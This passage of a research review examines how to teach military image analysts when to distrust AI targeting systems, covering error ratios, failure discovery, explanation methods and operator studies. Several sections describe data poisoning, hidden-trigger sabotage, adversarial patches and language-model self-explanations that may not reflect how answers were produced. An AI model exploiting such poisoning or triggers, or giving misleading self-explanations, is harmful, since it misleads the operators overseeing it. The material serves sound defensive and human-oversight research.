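|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 200 | 84 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Snow or overcast sky | 500 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Tanks in deep snow | 40 | 30 | 0.30 | 3.00 |

Adding a warning about overcast skies covers six more errors but makes operators doubt 300 more images, 294 of which the network labels correctly. The network mislabels three in four images that fit the warning about tanks in deep snow, but 70 of its 100 errors are on other images.

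Stringham and colleagues treat an error ratio of 0.5, or one wrong answer in three, as high enough to teach. They add that the right threshold depends on the use, and that a ratio of 0.33 might deserve attention in medical diagnosis. When an operator can decide alone, the threshold depends on the operator's own accuracy. A system with an error ratio of *r* is right in 1/(1 + *r*) of cases, so an operator with accuracy *a* does better alone when *r* is greater than (1 − *a*)/*a*. For an operator who is right 80% of the time, that threshold is 0.25. A cut-off of 0.5 would therefore leave out of training a condition in which the system is right only 70% of the time (a ratio of 0.43), even though the operator would be right 80% of the time alone. If that condition were snow, and snow also cut the operator's accuracy to 50%, the threshold would rise to 1 and the operator should keep following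 the system.

Coverage also changes with the mix of cases. If the unit moves north and 60% of its images show snow, the network gets 252 snow images and 8 clear ones wrong in every 1,000. Coverage rises to 0.97, while the error ratio stays at 0.72. In a desert, coverage is zero and teaching the warning wastes training time. Training staff could therefore keep one record of error ratios and recalculate coverage for each theatre, as long as snow affects the network the same way in the new theatre as in the old one.

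Some systems have few failures that meet such a standard. Stringham and colleagues sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each required and looked for skills on which a language model had an error ratio of at least 0.5. They found five such skills for GPT-3.5, and these accounted for 37.6% of its errors. For the more accurate GPT-4o they found only one, which accounted for 11.2%, although sorting the problems differently might have revealed more. If the same holds for newer models, operators of the best language models will have fewer warnings to learn, but those warnings will cover a smaller share of the errors.

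### Recovering known failure patterns

Stringham and colleagues used these groups, along with similar ones from a set of exam questions, to test whether four automated methods could find failures the researchers already knew about. Another language model, o3-mini, rated how well the best description from each method matched each known pattern, from 1 for no match to 5 for a perfect one. A person who rated one method's descriptions gave nearly the same scores.

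| Method | How it works | Lowest and highest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Gives GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asks what they have in common | 2.86 to 4.47 | 3.58 |
| D5 | Asks GPT-4o how the wrong answers differ from the right ones | 2.40 to 3.43 | 2.98 |
| IntegrAI | Groups similar questions, describes each group and refines the description with counterexamples | 2.40 to 3.13 | 2.89 |
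| Mapper graphs | Links neighbouring clusters of questions, merges those with many errors and describes the result | 1.67 to 4.53 | 3.25 |

The scores cover seven pairings of a model with a question set (six for mapper graphs), and the averages weight each pairing equally. For these scores, the methods did not see the models' written reasoning. Adding it helped in some cases and hurt in others.

Stringham and colleagues read the descriptions and found that those scoring 4 were generally detailed enough, while those scoring 3 often left out something important and could mislead. The simplest method had the highest average score, but it was still between 3 and 4. IntegrAI, the only one of the four methods that earlier researchers had used to teach people about a language model's failures, scored close to 3. Stringham and colleagues think its poor descriptions may explain why the earlier teaching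 did not help, and they tested the teaching step again with a different measure.

Under this scoring, a method gains credit for describing known patterns but loses none for adding false ones, and Stringham and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to judge everything a method produces. A method that returned dozens of plausible descriptions could score well and still leave a training officer to work out which were true, so Johnson and colleagues' check on fresh cases would still be necessary.

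### New places and deliberate deception

Even an accurate list of failures covers only the cases that were tested. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program that had performed well under good conditions. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first handled data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. It then had to find several missiles using data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on the new data, while its confidence was 90%.

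The figures are rough, and Defense One does not report how many images the test used. The angle and the number of missiles both changed, so the test cannot separate their effects. Air Force Times, which dates Simpson's account to 2021, describes the 25% as accuracy "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test. The result still shows why operators cannot rely on a confidence score in place of a list of known failures. An operator who rechecked only low-scoring outputs would probably have accepted most of this program's errors.

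More accuracy figures exist for Maven, but they are hard to compare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relays an accuracy of about 80% for people, vehicles and buildings a week after the first combat trials began. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. Maven's rate fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. That figure covers bad conditions in general, so it does not measure the effect of snow alone. It may also describe software from 2023. Manson, who reported on Maven for Bloomberg, told Tech Policy Press that she saw a demonstration at the 18th Airborne Corps that year.

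The figures in Manson's book appeared more recently but may describe older software. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan but 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people stood out against green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. US forces left Afghanistan in 2021, so the first figure probably reflects models at least five years old. The review also says that the algorithms struggled with snow in Ukraine. None of these figures shows how accurate Maven is today, but they all show that a change of place or weather can cut accuracy by half or more. The Republic of Agora (2025) urges the Pentagon to develop tools to measure and predict the accuracy of its algorithms. Such predictions would help operators in a new theatre, who start work before anyone has collected many local errors.

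Developers can fix a failure of this kind with new data, which makes the old warning false. A 2026 paper by the US advocacy group ARI reports that Maven had been trained on images of Afghanistan and was of little use for tracking refugees in Ukraine when Russia invaded, until the developers added satellite images of Ukraine. In the snow example, suppose that a similar fix raises the network's accuracy in snow to 90%. Operators cannot tell from the images that the warning is out of date, and those who still ignore the network in snow get 80% of those images right instead of 90%, which lowers the team's overall accuracy by two percentage points.

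Retraining may also be slow because suitable images are scarce. *Point, click, destroy* says that training a single algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images, and Defense One notes that photographs of Chinese or Russian surface-to-air missiles are much harder to get than photographs of pedestrians and streetlights. Developers can generate artificial images, but if they also use them to look for failures, they may find only the failures that those images happen to reproduce.

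An enemy, unlike the weather, can adapt to the list. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. If an enemy learns that a network misses vehicles under a certain pattern of netting, the enemy can use that netting everywhere, and a failure that was rare in testing will become common in use. Coverage calculated from past cases therefore understates how much such a failure matters. A written list of failure modes would also be valuable to an enemy, so the military has a reason to restrict it, possibly from the operators who need it most.

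ARI also describes attacks that exploit how networks learn. Researchers put pieces of tape on a stop sign and made a network mistake it for a speed limit sign. An operator who looks at the image will still see a stop sign, so a habit of checking images helps even against tricks nobody has listed. Data poisoning is harder to catch. If an enemy manipulates the training data, the network may consistently label certain civilian vehicles as military, and testers will find the pattern only if their own test data include those vehicles with correct labels.

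### When the system itself changes

An update can make the list wrong even if the enemy and the weather stay the same. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) tested this with their assembly-line game in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*. Workers spent 75 rounds learning where the AI adviser, Marvin, erred, and then received a version that was right 85% of the time instead of 80%. For one group, the new version erred only on objects the old one had also got wrong, while for a second group it erred on objects the old one had got right. The first group scored higher than workers who had no update. The second scored lower than those workers, although its adviser had become more accurate, because its members had to relearn where the adviser erred.

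The snow example shows how this can happen. Suppose an update raises the network's accuracy in snow from 58% to 90% but lowers it to 60% on clear images taken at dusk, which make up a tenth of the total. Accuracy on other clear images stays at 98%.

| How the operator decides | Team accuracy before the update | Team accuracy after the update |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 90% | 92.6% |
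| Follows it except in snow | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Follows it except at dusk | 88.2% | 94.6% |

The well-trained operator goes from doing 4.4 points better than always following the system to doing two points worse. An instructor told only that the network's accuracy has risen from 90% to 92.6% would have no reason to change the training.

Bansal and colleagues measure this danger with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They trained classifiers on 200 examples and again on 5,000, using data on repeat offending, hospital deaths and unpaid loans. The larger training set always improved performance, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. Such a large increase in data probably exaggerates the effect of a routine update. A high score does not guarantee that an update is safe. In the snow example, the old version labelled 900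 images correctly, and the new version could label up to 862 of those correctly too, a score of about 96%. The 38 new errors, all at dusk, are enough to lower the trained operator's accuracy by 3.8 points.

Developers can reduce the problem during training. Bansal and colleagues add a second term to the usual penalty *L*:

*L*<sub>c</sub> = *L* + *λD*

*D* applies the penalty a second time, but only to cases that the old version got right, and *λ* sets the weight of this second penalty. Training therefore penalizes new errors more heavily than old errors left unfixed. In tests of the method, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy more. The method does not remove outdated warnings, because a repaired failure counts as fully compatible. Military operators, who often see results late or not at all, could keep overriding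 the system for months after such a repair.

Replacing a model can change the whole list. Stringham and colleagues found seven teachable groups of mathematics problems for each of two versions of Claude 3 and four for the third. A unit that has taught its analysts when to doubt one language model cannot assume the same warnings apply to the new one.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, as quoted by ARI, calls for adoption at "wartime speed". According to Air Force Times, the Deputy Secretary of Defense signed a memo in March 2026 to push Maven's adoption across all military branches by September. Neither statement specifies how often models will be updated, but faster adoption leaves less time to test each version, and wider adoption means testing it in more places.

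Rechecking a known failure takes much less work than finding a new one. With fifty labelled snow images, a tester could measure an accuracy of 58% to within about 14 points, which is enough to show whether an update had raised it to 90%. Developers can look for new failures by running the old and new versions on the same images and grouping the cases that only the old version got right. ARI proposes that Congress require suppliers to document known failure modes, appropriate uses and representative training data before they win a contract. Instructors could start from such a document, but they would also need the date, software version and test conditions behind each entry to know when that entry no longer applies.

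## Teaching operators which features a network uses

An operator who knows that the network fails in snow because it partly depends on churned soil to recognise tanks can predict untested failures that a warning about snow wouldn't cover, such as missing a tank on tarmac or calling a tractor in a muddy field a tank. That knowledge would also carry over to a new theatre better than a list of local failures. Researchers have developed several ways to show people a network's features, and have used prediction tests to check whether people learn from them.

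The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded some of this work through its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme, announced in August 2016. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who took part in the programme, write in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* that it aimed to make high-performing networks understandable to users as well as developers, without sacrificing performance. In *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, Davis, Glenski and colleagues (2020) credit the announcement with making "appropriate trust" a common phrase among researchers. They would prefer researchers to measure what an explanation helps people do. They recommend an experiment in which two groups do the same task, one with the system's output and the explanation, the other with the output alone.

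### Highlighting parts of an image

A saliency map colours the parts of an image that influenced the network's output most. One well-known method comes from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*. It works on convolutional networks, whose layers scan an image for small patterns and keep track of where each one occurs. The last of these layers produces many grids of numbers, called feature maps, and each grid records how strongly one learned pattern is present at each position. To explain the label "tank", Grad-CAM takes four steps:

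1. It runs the image through the network and keeps the feature maps *Aₖ* and the score *y* for "tank".
2. It calculates how fast the score would change if each number in each feature map rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient.
3. It averages the gradients over the *Z* positions of each feature map, which gives the map a weight: *αₖ* = (1/*Z*) Σ ∂*y*/∂*Aₖ*(*i*, *j*).
4. At each position it adds up the weighted feature maps and replaces any negative total with zero: max(0, Σ *αₖAₖ*(*i*, *j*)). It displays the result as colours over the image.

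Suppose a network has three feature maps, which respond to churned soil (weight 0.5), gun barrels (0.2) and canvas (−0.4). The canvas weight is negative because canvas usually means a truck.

| Position in the image | Soil | Barrel | Canvas | Weighted total | Shown on the map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground behind the vehicle | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Gun | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Tarpaulin over the hull | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.22 | 0 |

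The map is brightest on the soil, so an instructor could use it to teach operators that the network relies on the soil. But the map is blank on the tarpaulin, which lowered the score, and an operator could wrongly infer that the tarpaulin had no effect. A crew that covered the whole tank might hide it from the network, and an operator would not learn this from the map.

The map is also coarse. For the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell spans 16 pixels of an image 224 pixels wide. A vehicle 20 pixels long in an aerial image covers about two cells, so the colour over it cannot show whether the network used the turret or the mud beside it. Other methods produce finer maps, but these also don't show which feature of the coloured area the network uses. An operator who sees colour on a turret may assume that the network uses the turret's shape,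 as an analyst would, when it may depend on the turret's shadow or paint.

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out two further limitations of saliency maps. A map cannot highlight contrast or lighting, because these belong to the whole image, and it may draw attention away from them. When a network misses an object, the map for that object is usually almost empty, because the network found little evidence to highlight. Maps therefore help least with missed targets, which operators already find hard to notice.

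### Concepts and edited images

Concept-based explanations start from an idea that a person can name. In TCAV, a method Kim and colleagues published in 2018, a tester collects images that show the concept, such as churned soil, and a set of random images. A program finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that best separates the two sets. For each tank image, it then checks whether shifting those numbers slightly in that direction would raise the network's score for "tank". The TCAV score is the fraction of tank images for which it would, so 90 out of 100 gives 0.9.

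A score of 0.9 means that strengthening the concept would raise the network's output for 90% of the images, even if only slightly. An operator could easily misread it as a strong effect. The score also depends on everything the tester's pictures of the concept have in common. If the pictures of churned soil are all darker than the others, the score may partly measure darkness.

Other methods find concepts inside a network automatically and then name them. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examined names that language models had given to features of another language model. In a hand-checked sample of 60 cases, 92% of the names at least partly fitted the examples that most strongly activated the feature, but such names did not reliably describe how the feature behaved on other text. An image feature named "snow" after its ten strongest examples could also respond to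 white sand, or fail to respond to dirty snow. Recent studies of concepts in image networks often test only whether people recognise the concepts. The 58 participants in *ConEx* (2026) matched highlighted concepts to sets of examples and described them in a word or two, and the 38 volunteers in *FaCT* (2025) judged whether a concept had a recognisable meaning. Neither task required predicting what the network would do.

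A counterfactual edit changes part of an image and shows the user the network's new output. In *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2021) studied a network that answers questions about photographs. It correctly named the sport in a picture of tennis and a picture of baseball, so a user might conclude that it could tell the two apart. When a program erased the racket from the tennis picture, the network changed its answer to "baseball".

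Edits can also mislead. The program that fills the hole often leaves visible flaws, and these flaws, rather than the missing object, may change the network's output. And if either churned soil or a gun barrel is enough for the label "tank", erasing only one does not change the label, so an operator who saw the two edits separately would conclude that neither matters. Many different changes can alter an output, so even with correct edits, someone must choose which ones to show, and programs cannot yet do this reliably. Druce and colleagues give the example of flowers that died for lack of water. The flowers would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen of England had watered them, but only the gardener belongs in the explanation.

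### What people could predict afterwards

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran the largest of these prediction tests, with 1,150 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's labels, with or without saliency maps, and then predicted its labels for seven new images without maps. One network distinguished huskies from wolves by whether the background was snow or grass. In the last round, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of its labels correctly, compared with 63% for people who had studied the images without maps. This example is close to the case of the tank on churned soil, and it shows that maps can teach people about a large, visible cue that determines most of a network's labels.

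Maps also helped, though less, with a network that sorted leaves from two plant families the participants were unlikely to know. With a third network, which often confused kit foxes and red foxes, none of the six types of map helped. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a map shows where the relevant pixels are but not what about them matters. Across the three tasks, maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. By the same reasoning, a map could teach an analyst that a network depends on mud but not how it distinguishes two similar tanks.

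Colin and colleagues also compared their results with a standard automatic measure of faithfulness, which checks whether the highlighted pixels drive the network's output. Some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful to people. A supplier can therefore show that a map reflects the network accurately without showing that operators will learn from it.

Alqaraawi and colleagues tested 64 people with technical backgrounds on a network that labelled everyday objects. For each of 14 photographs, participants studied 12 similar examples with the network's results and predicted whether it would recognise a cat or a horse in the photograph. Those who also saw saliency maps for the examples were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for the rest, a difference of less than one photograph out of 14. The network was wrong on eight of the 14, so a person who predicted an error every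 time would have scored 57%, more than the group without maps. Across all groups, participants correctly predicted 79% of the correct detections, 47% of the false alarms and 37% of the misses. The researchers caution that they did not design the study to compare these types of case.

The maps had a clearer effect on what participants talked about. Features that a map could highlight, such as ears or legs, made up 84% of the features participants thought the network used when they had maps, and 55% when they didn't. An instructor who asked trainees to list the network's features might mistake this shift for learning, even though the participants' predictions had barely improved.

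In two experiments, saliency maps made people worse at identifying a network's errors. Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, told 150 online workers that a network had mislabelled a photograph and asked them to pick the incorrect label it had given from five options. The maps lowered accuracy from 81% to 73% in the first experiment and from 73% to 63% in the second, which gave the same photographs to separate groups. Accuracy fell most when the network had confused similar-looking objects or relied on the background. For background errors in the second experiment, it fell from 59% to 41%, although only 18 photographs were of this kind.

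The tasks differ, which may explain why this seems to contradict the husky result. Colin's participants saw repeated examples of a single cue, while Shen and Huang's workers had to explain a different error in each photograph. The workers also saw five maps at once, from three methods. The four other options were random labels, so common sense already helped them a lot. For example, someone who knows that a picture shows a bathroom can guess "shower curtain" without a map.

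Alipour and colleagues tested counterfactual edits twice, also with online workers and DARPA funding. In the first test, people predicted whether erasing an object from a picture would change the network's answer. Those who had seen the effect of two other edits to the picture scored 67%, compared with 61% for those who had not. The scoring gave no credit for always making the same prediction. In the second test, people predicted whether the network would answer the same question correctly for a new photograph, which is closer to an operator's problem.

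| Examples people saw first | Predicted correctly when the network was right | Predicted correctly when the network was wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 45.6% | 58.0% |
| Two random pictures and questions | 78.3% | 46.3% | 62.3% |
| Edits to areas chosen from where people look | 73.1% | 54.5% | 63.8% |
| Edits to areas chosen from the network's own attention | 77.2% | 42.8% | 60.0% |
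| Real photographs with a different answer | 85.9% | 43.8% | 64.9% |

Attention here means the internal weights that set how much each part of an image contributes to the model's answer. The real photographs gave the best average, but all of that gain came from people getting better at anticipating the model's correct answers. Only the edits based on where people look clearly helped participants anticipate its errors, and these required volunteers to mark the relevant areas first. The fully automatic edits, which a military could produce in bulk for its own images, did worse than random examples.

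All these image experiments date from 2020 to 2022, and the participants were not imagery analysts. Analysts might get more from a map because they know which parts of a vehicle distinguish it, or they might be quicker to assume that the network uses those parts. Newer networks may also differ, but however good the network is, a map in this format would still show only where in the image the features it used are, not what they are.

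### Cues that nobody suspected

Testers who do not know what to look for have a harder task than people in the husky test, who learned about a cue that was visible in every example. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built networks with a known flaw and checked whether explanations exposed it. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of all the youngest patients in a training set, so that the network learned to estimate age from the tag. Other networks learned to depend on a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as dependent on a cue if adding the cue to other images switched the label more than 85% of the time.

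Saliency maps highlighted the tag in images that contained it, but they also tended to do so for networks that ignored the tag. When an image had no tag, the maps did not show that the network depended on one. TCAV raised fewer false alarms. It also detected the tag and the stripes, but only if the tester included them in the concepts tested. Neither approach reliably detected the blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

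Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend a network that identifies dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some learned beforehand which irrelevant cues the network might be using. The median ratings for a network that did depend on such a cue were:

| Explanation | No warning about cues | Warning about cues |
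|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations made people hesitate about the flawed network but not reject it. When people were warned, only TCAV led them to reject it. The warning also lowered the median rating of a sound network from 4 to 3 among people who saw no explanation.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a way to compare explanation methods on unknown cues and argues that some of them may be effective. But a method's score does not show that a person would notice the cue in the explanation. Colin and colleagues also describe an experiment on synthetic images in which neither concept-based nor counterfactual explanations helped people identify the features that biased a network.

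These methods are therefore better at confirming a suspicion than at raising one. A unit could combine them with the error-grouping programs that d'Eon and colleagues and Eyuboglu and colleagues developed. If such a program groups together missed tanks that all stand on tarmac, testers have reason to suspect that the network relies on soil and can check this with TCAV. They could then tell operators the finding in a sentence, without showing them the maps.

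### Explanations in a language model's own words

A language model can explain its answer, and an analyst could mistake the explanation for a record of how the model reached it. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, note that earlier studies found such explanations can be unrelated to the process that produced the answer. They tested whether the explanations are useful anyway. People saw a model's answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted its answer to a changed version, such as one about a sports car. The test used 50 questions with seven variations each, and people made their predictions first without and then with an explanation by GPT-4.

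The explanations improved people's predictions. They also helped two language models that took a similar test. The weaker model gained about twice as much as the stronger one, which could already predict many of the answers without help. An analyst who reads why a model ranked one target above another may likewise be able to predict how the ranking would change if the first target moved. But if the explanation repeated a false report, it would make it harder for the analyst to judge whether the ranking was right, even though it would help them predict it.

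*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) calls this type of test counterfactual simulation, unlike forward simulation, in which people are given an input and predict the output before seeing it. Because human participants are expensive, researchers increasingly use language models in their place for both kinds of test. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these language models can predict correctly without using the explanation, so a good score from one is weak evidence that an analyst would learn anything from it.

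### The StarCraft study

Druce and colleagues wanted to explain the behaviour of agents, which are programs that choose actions, and began with the Atari game Amidar. Their agent had learned by trial and error, usually finished most of the first level and seemed to dodge enemies skilfully. They wanted to tell users, for example, that it had turned west to avoid an enemy and would otherwise have gone straight on. But they could not get sensible explanations from it. When they removed enemies, or marked part of the board as already visited, the agent's score collapsed. It had memorised good moves for familiar positions, so it had no general rule to explain. If a military system were similarly brittle, instructors could teach operators only where it fails.

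The team used StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, for their main study. On a custom map, two groups of five marines defended a base against waves of three enemies. The player could control both groups or hand one to an AI agent. Controlling both split the player's attention, so a good agent was useful. Each surviving marine earned 20 points, and an undamaged supply depot earned 100.

The researchers planted failures in the AI to give players a reason to learn when to use it. These failures made it do badly in about a third of the waves. One hidden rule made the AI fail if an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. The AI's marines then stopped shooting and walked towards the enemy.

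After the game, players could review the AI's decisions using a replay, a timeline of its actions, a plot of its confidence, and counterfactual explanations. These explanations named the factors behind each action, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map. An experimenter led each player through the review, and the player read explanations aloud and interpreted them before exploring freely.

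After the explanations, players understood better when the AI would do well, used it more selectively and scored higher. The researchers found no evidence of significant improvement without explanations. They were more surprised that many players, once they understood a hidden rule, used their own marines to draw enemies out of the dangerous quarter, so that the rule's condition no longer held and the AI kept fighting. A drone operator who knows that a network fails on images from directly overhead could similarly fly a lower approach instead of just ignoring the output.

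Druce and colleagues show the improvement in a chart but present the full findings elsewhere, so their account alone is not enough to compare the result with the image experiments. Players also encountered the AI first without explanations and then with them, so practice may account for part of the improvement. *CausalXRL* (2026), which also uses cause-and-effect diagrams to explain agents in real-time strategy games, found a benefit too. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about an agent more accurately when they had the diagram for a particular decision, although they found feedback loops in the diagrams harder to interpret.

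Druce and colleagues also report that some players held stubbornly to wrong beliefs about the AI. The players had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II and expected the AI to behave like the polished opponents in commercial games. After a few failures, several called it terrible and were reluctant to use it. Some understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Others said the AI was "scared of the big enemies", or mistook its habit of attacking the nearest enemy for tactics. Dreyfuss and Raux measured the same projections with mathematics problems. Clear contrasts between good and bad performance, each with a consistent explanation, helped to correct these beliefs.

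### Why a planted failure is easier to learn

A planted failure follows a rule that someone wrote. The StarCraft rule used things that players could see and count, so the explanation could state it in full. If players know that the rule pairs a quarter of the map with an odd or even number of marines, only eight rules are possible. A natural failure, however, may depend on a pattern of pixels that has no name. Druce and colleagues give the example of a network that fails to detect a pedestrian. A user would like to hear that brighter clothing would have helped, but the network's input is pixels, and translating between pixels and concepts such as clothing can produce false explanations.

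The planted rule is also consistent, whereas the network in the snow example still labels 58% of snow images correctly. The rule applies often enough that a player who watches 30 waves sees about ten failures. If a network fails on a type of camouflage that appears in one image out of 200, an analyst who studies 30 random images has a 14% chance (1 − 0.995³⁰) of seeing that camouflage at all. The analyst also may never learn that the label was wrong, whereas the player sees each failure happen.

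Because the researchers knew the rule, they could also check that the explanations were correct and choose examples that illustrated it. An instructor explaining a natural failure has no known rule to check against and may teach a wrong description. About a quarter of the students' descriptions of Domino's groups were wrong. The StarCraft study is therefore good evidence that people can learn and exploit a simple rule once they have an accurate explanation of it, but much weaker evidence that explanations will reveal a fielded network's failures.

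The closest military counterpart to these planted failures is sabotage with a hidden trigger. The trigger could be as simple and consistent as the rule in the game, and operators could avoid it once someone told them what it was. But in the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues, explanations of images without the cue did not reveal that the network depended on it, and an adversary would keep the trigger out of the images used for testing and training.

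## Telling operators where the system fails

An operator can use the warning "the network often misses tanks in snow" without knowing which features cause the problem. But the operator has to recognise the images that the warning covers, and needs a better option than accepting the network's output. Researchers have tested such warnings mostly on online workers, who had difficulty with both.

### Turning a failure mode into a lesson

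In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) automated the whole process with a program called IntegrAI, one of the four methods that Stringham and colleagues later compared. IntegrAI looks for groups of cases where people rely on an AI when they would do better alone, or ignore it when it would do better. The groups therefore depend on people's habits and skills as well as on the system's errors.

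A language model then describes each group, starting from 15 examples inside it and five outside. To check the description, the program searches for a case outside the group that fits the description well and a case inside the group that fits it badly. The language model then uses both cases to write a new description. One group consisted of photographs of empty highways at night. The first description mentioned the highway, the night and the weather but not the absence of cars, because the photographs' captions mentioned cars only when there were some. After the program found a busy city street that resembled the description, the language model added that the highway was not congested.

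An instructor who writes the snow lesson by hand can use counterexamples in the same way, such as images of frost, haze and pale sand. These look like snow but do not cause the network to fail, and trainees who see only snow images may learn to distrust every pale image. The lesson should also include snow images that the network labelled correctly, or trainees may conclude that the network always fails in snow.

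In the 2023 study, each lesson had three steps:

1. The learner decided on one case from the group, with the AI's answer on the screen.
2. The learner found out whether the decision and the AI's answer were correct.
3. The learner saw the description of the group, more examples, the accuracy of people and of the AI on such cases, and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI.

Learners then repeated the lessons they had got wrong. Some lessons encouraged learners to rely on the AI. One told them to use its answers to exam questions about marketing, where the AI was right 92% of the time and people 40%. The final test used new cases and gave no feedback. A test of the snow lesson would need clear and frosty images as well as snowy ones, because a trainee who always distrusts the AI would get full marks on snowy images alone.

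### Warnings beside the image

The simplest alternative to a lesson is to display a warning when it applies. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this with 225 online workers. Each worker did one of three tasks: telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, sorting satellite images into ten classes, or identifying ten kinds of bird. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's answers, and some also saw a warning beside each case of a kind the AI often got wrong, with the AI's accuracy on such cases.

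The researchers invented the AI's answers to control its errors. Each person judged 30 cases. The AI got 19 of the 20 ordinary cases right, but two of the five cases of one difficult kind and one of the five of another. In the satellite task, the difficult images showed clouds and glaciers, or meadows and golf courses.

People who had the AI and warnings scored about 14 percentage points higher on the reviews and 8 points higher on the birds than people working alone. But they did not score significantly higher on either task than people who had the AI without warnings, the comparison that measures what the warnings add. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

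On the satellite images, neither the AI nor the warnings made a significant difference. People working alone got about 90% right. If they were equally accurate on every kind of image, their best policy was to follow the AI on the 20 ordinary images and ignore it on the other ten. That would give 28 correct answers out of 30, or 93%, so even perfect use of the warnings could add only three points. Cabrera and colleagues believe that people also noticed most of the AI's errors without help. The images showed whole landscapes, and telling a meadow from a golf course takes little training. Analysts looking for small vehicles in poor light would miss more errors and might gain more from a warning, but the experiment didn't include such a task.

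The warning helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw the AI's answers without the warning did worse on these birds than people working alone, and the warning removed this harm. This was probably partly because people who knew the AI confused the two species also knew which answer to consider instead.

On the fake reviews, the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the reviews they covered. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants knew the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it. There were only two possible answers, so if the AI is right 20% of the time, choosing the opposite answer is right 80% of the time, compared with an average of 56% for people working alone. Most participants evidently did not work this out from the accuracy figure, so a military warning should state what to do as well as how accurate the AI is. However,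 few real failure modes are bad enough to justify reversing the output. In snow, an operator who reversed it would be right only 42% of the time.

The software in this experiment always correctly identified the cases a warning covered. In actual use, either the operator or another program has to recognise those cases, and both can make mistakes.

### What people conclude from examples

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, proposed a mathematical model of how people extend a lesson to new cases. A learner who meets a new case *z* compares it with the examples from training. Example *i* applies if

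*K*(*z*, *zᵢ*) > *γᵢ*

where *K* measures how similar the two cases are and *γᵢ* is the similarity the learner requires. The examples that apply then vote on whether to rely on the AI, and the more similar ones count for more. If none applies, the learner falls back on earlier expectations. Suppose an analyst has seen the network miss one tank in snow. If *γ* is too low, the analyst will distrust pale desert images too. If it is too high, the analyst will distrust only images of the same hillside.

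A program can use this model to choose which examples to teach, each time adding the one that would most improve the learner's decisions. If learners generalise as the model assumes and never apply an example too broadly, this method removes at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the error that the best set of the same size would remove. In one simulation with small photographs, four examples raised a learner's accuracy from 91.0% to 96.3%.

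Another simulation tested what information about the learner the program needs. With no information withheld, accuracy after 30 examples was 6.4 points below the best possible. The gap was 6.9 points when the program lacked information about the learner's prior expectations of the AI, and 13.5 points when it lacked information about the learner's own errors. A military that wants to choose lessons this way should therefore measure where its analysts make mistakes, as well as where the network does.

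Real learners did much worse. Mozannar and colleagues recruited 150 online workers to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Their simulated AI was always right on some topics, such as music or soccer, and always wrong on others. Fifty workers studied nine examples. For each one, they answered a question, saw the correct answer and the AI's, looked at two contrasting examples and a list of typical words, and wrote a rule in their own words. They were then tested on 15 new questions with their rules on the screen. They could answer each question themselves or leave it to the AI without seeing its answer first.

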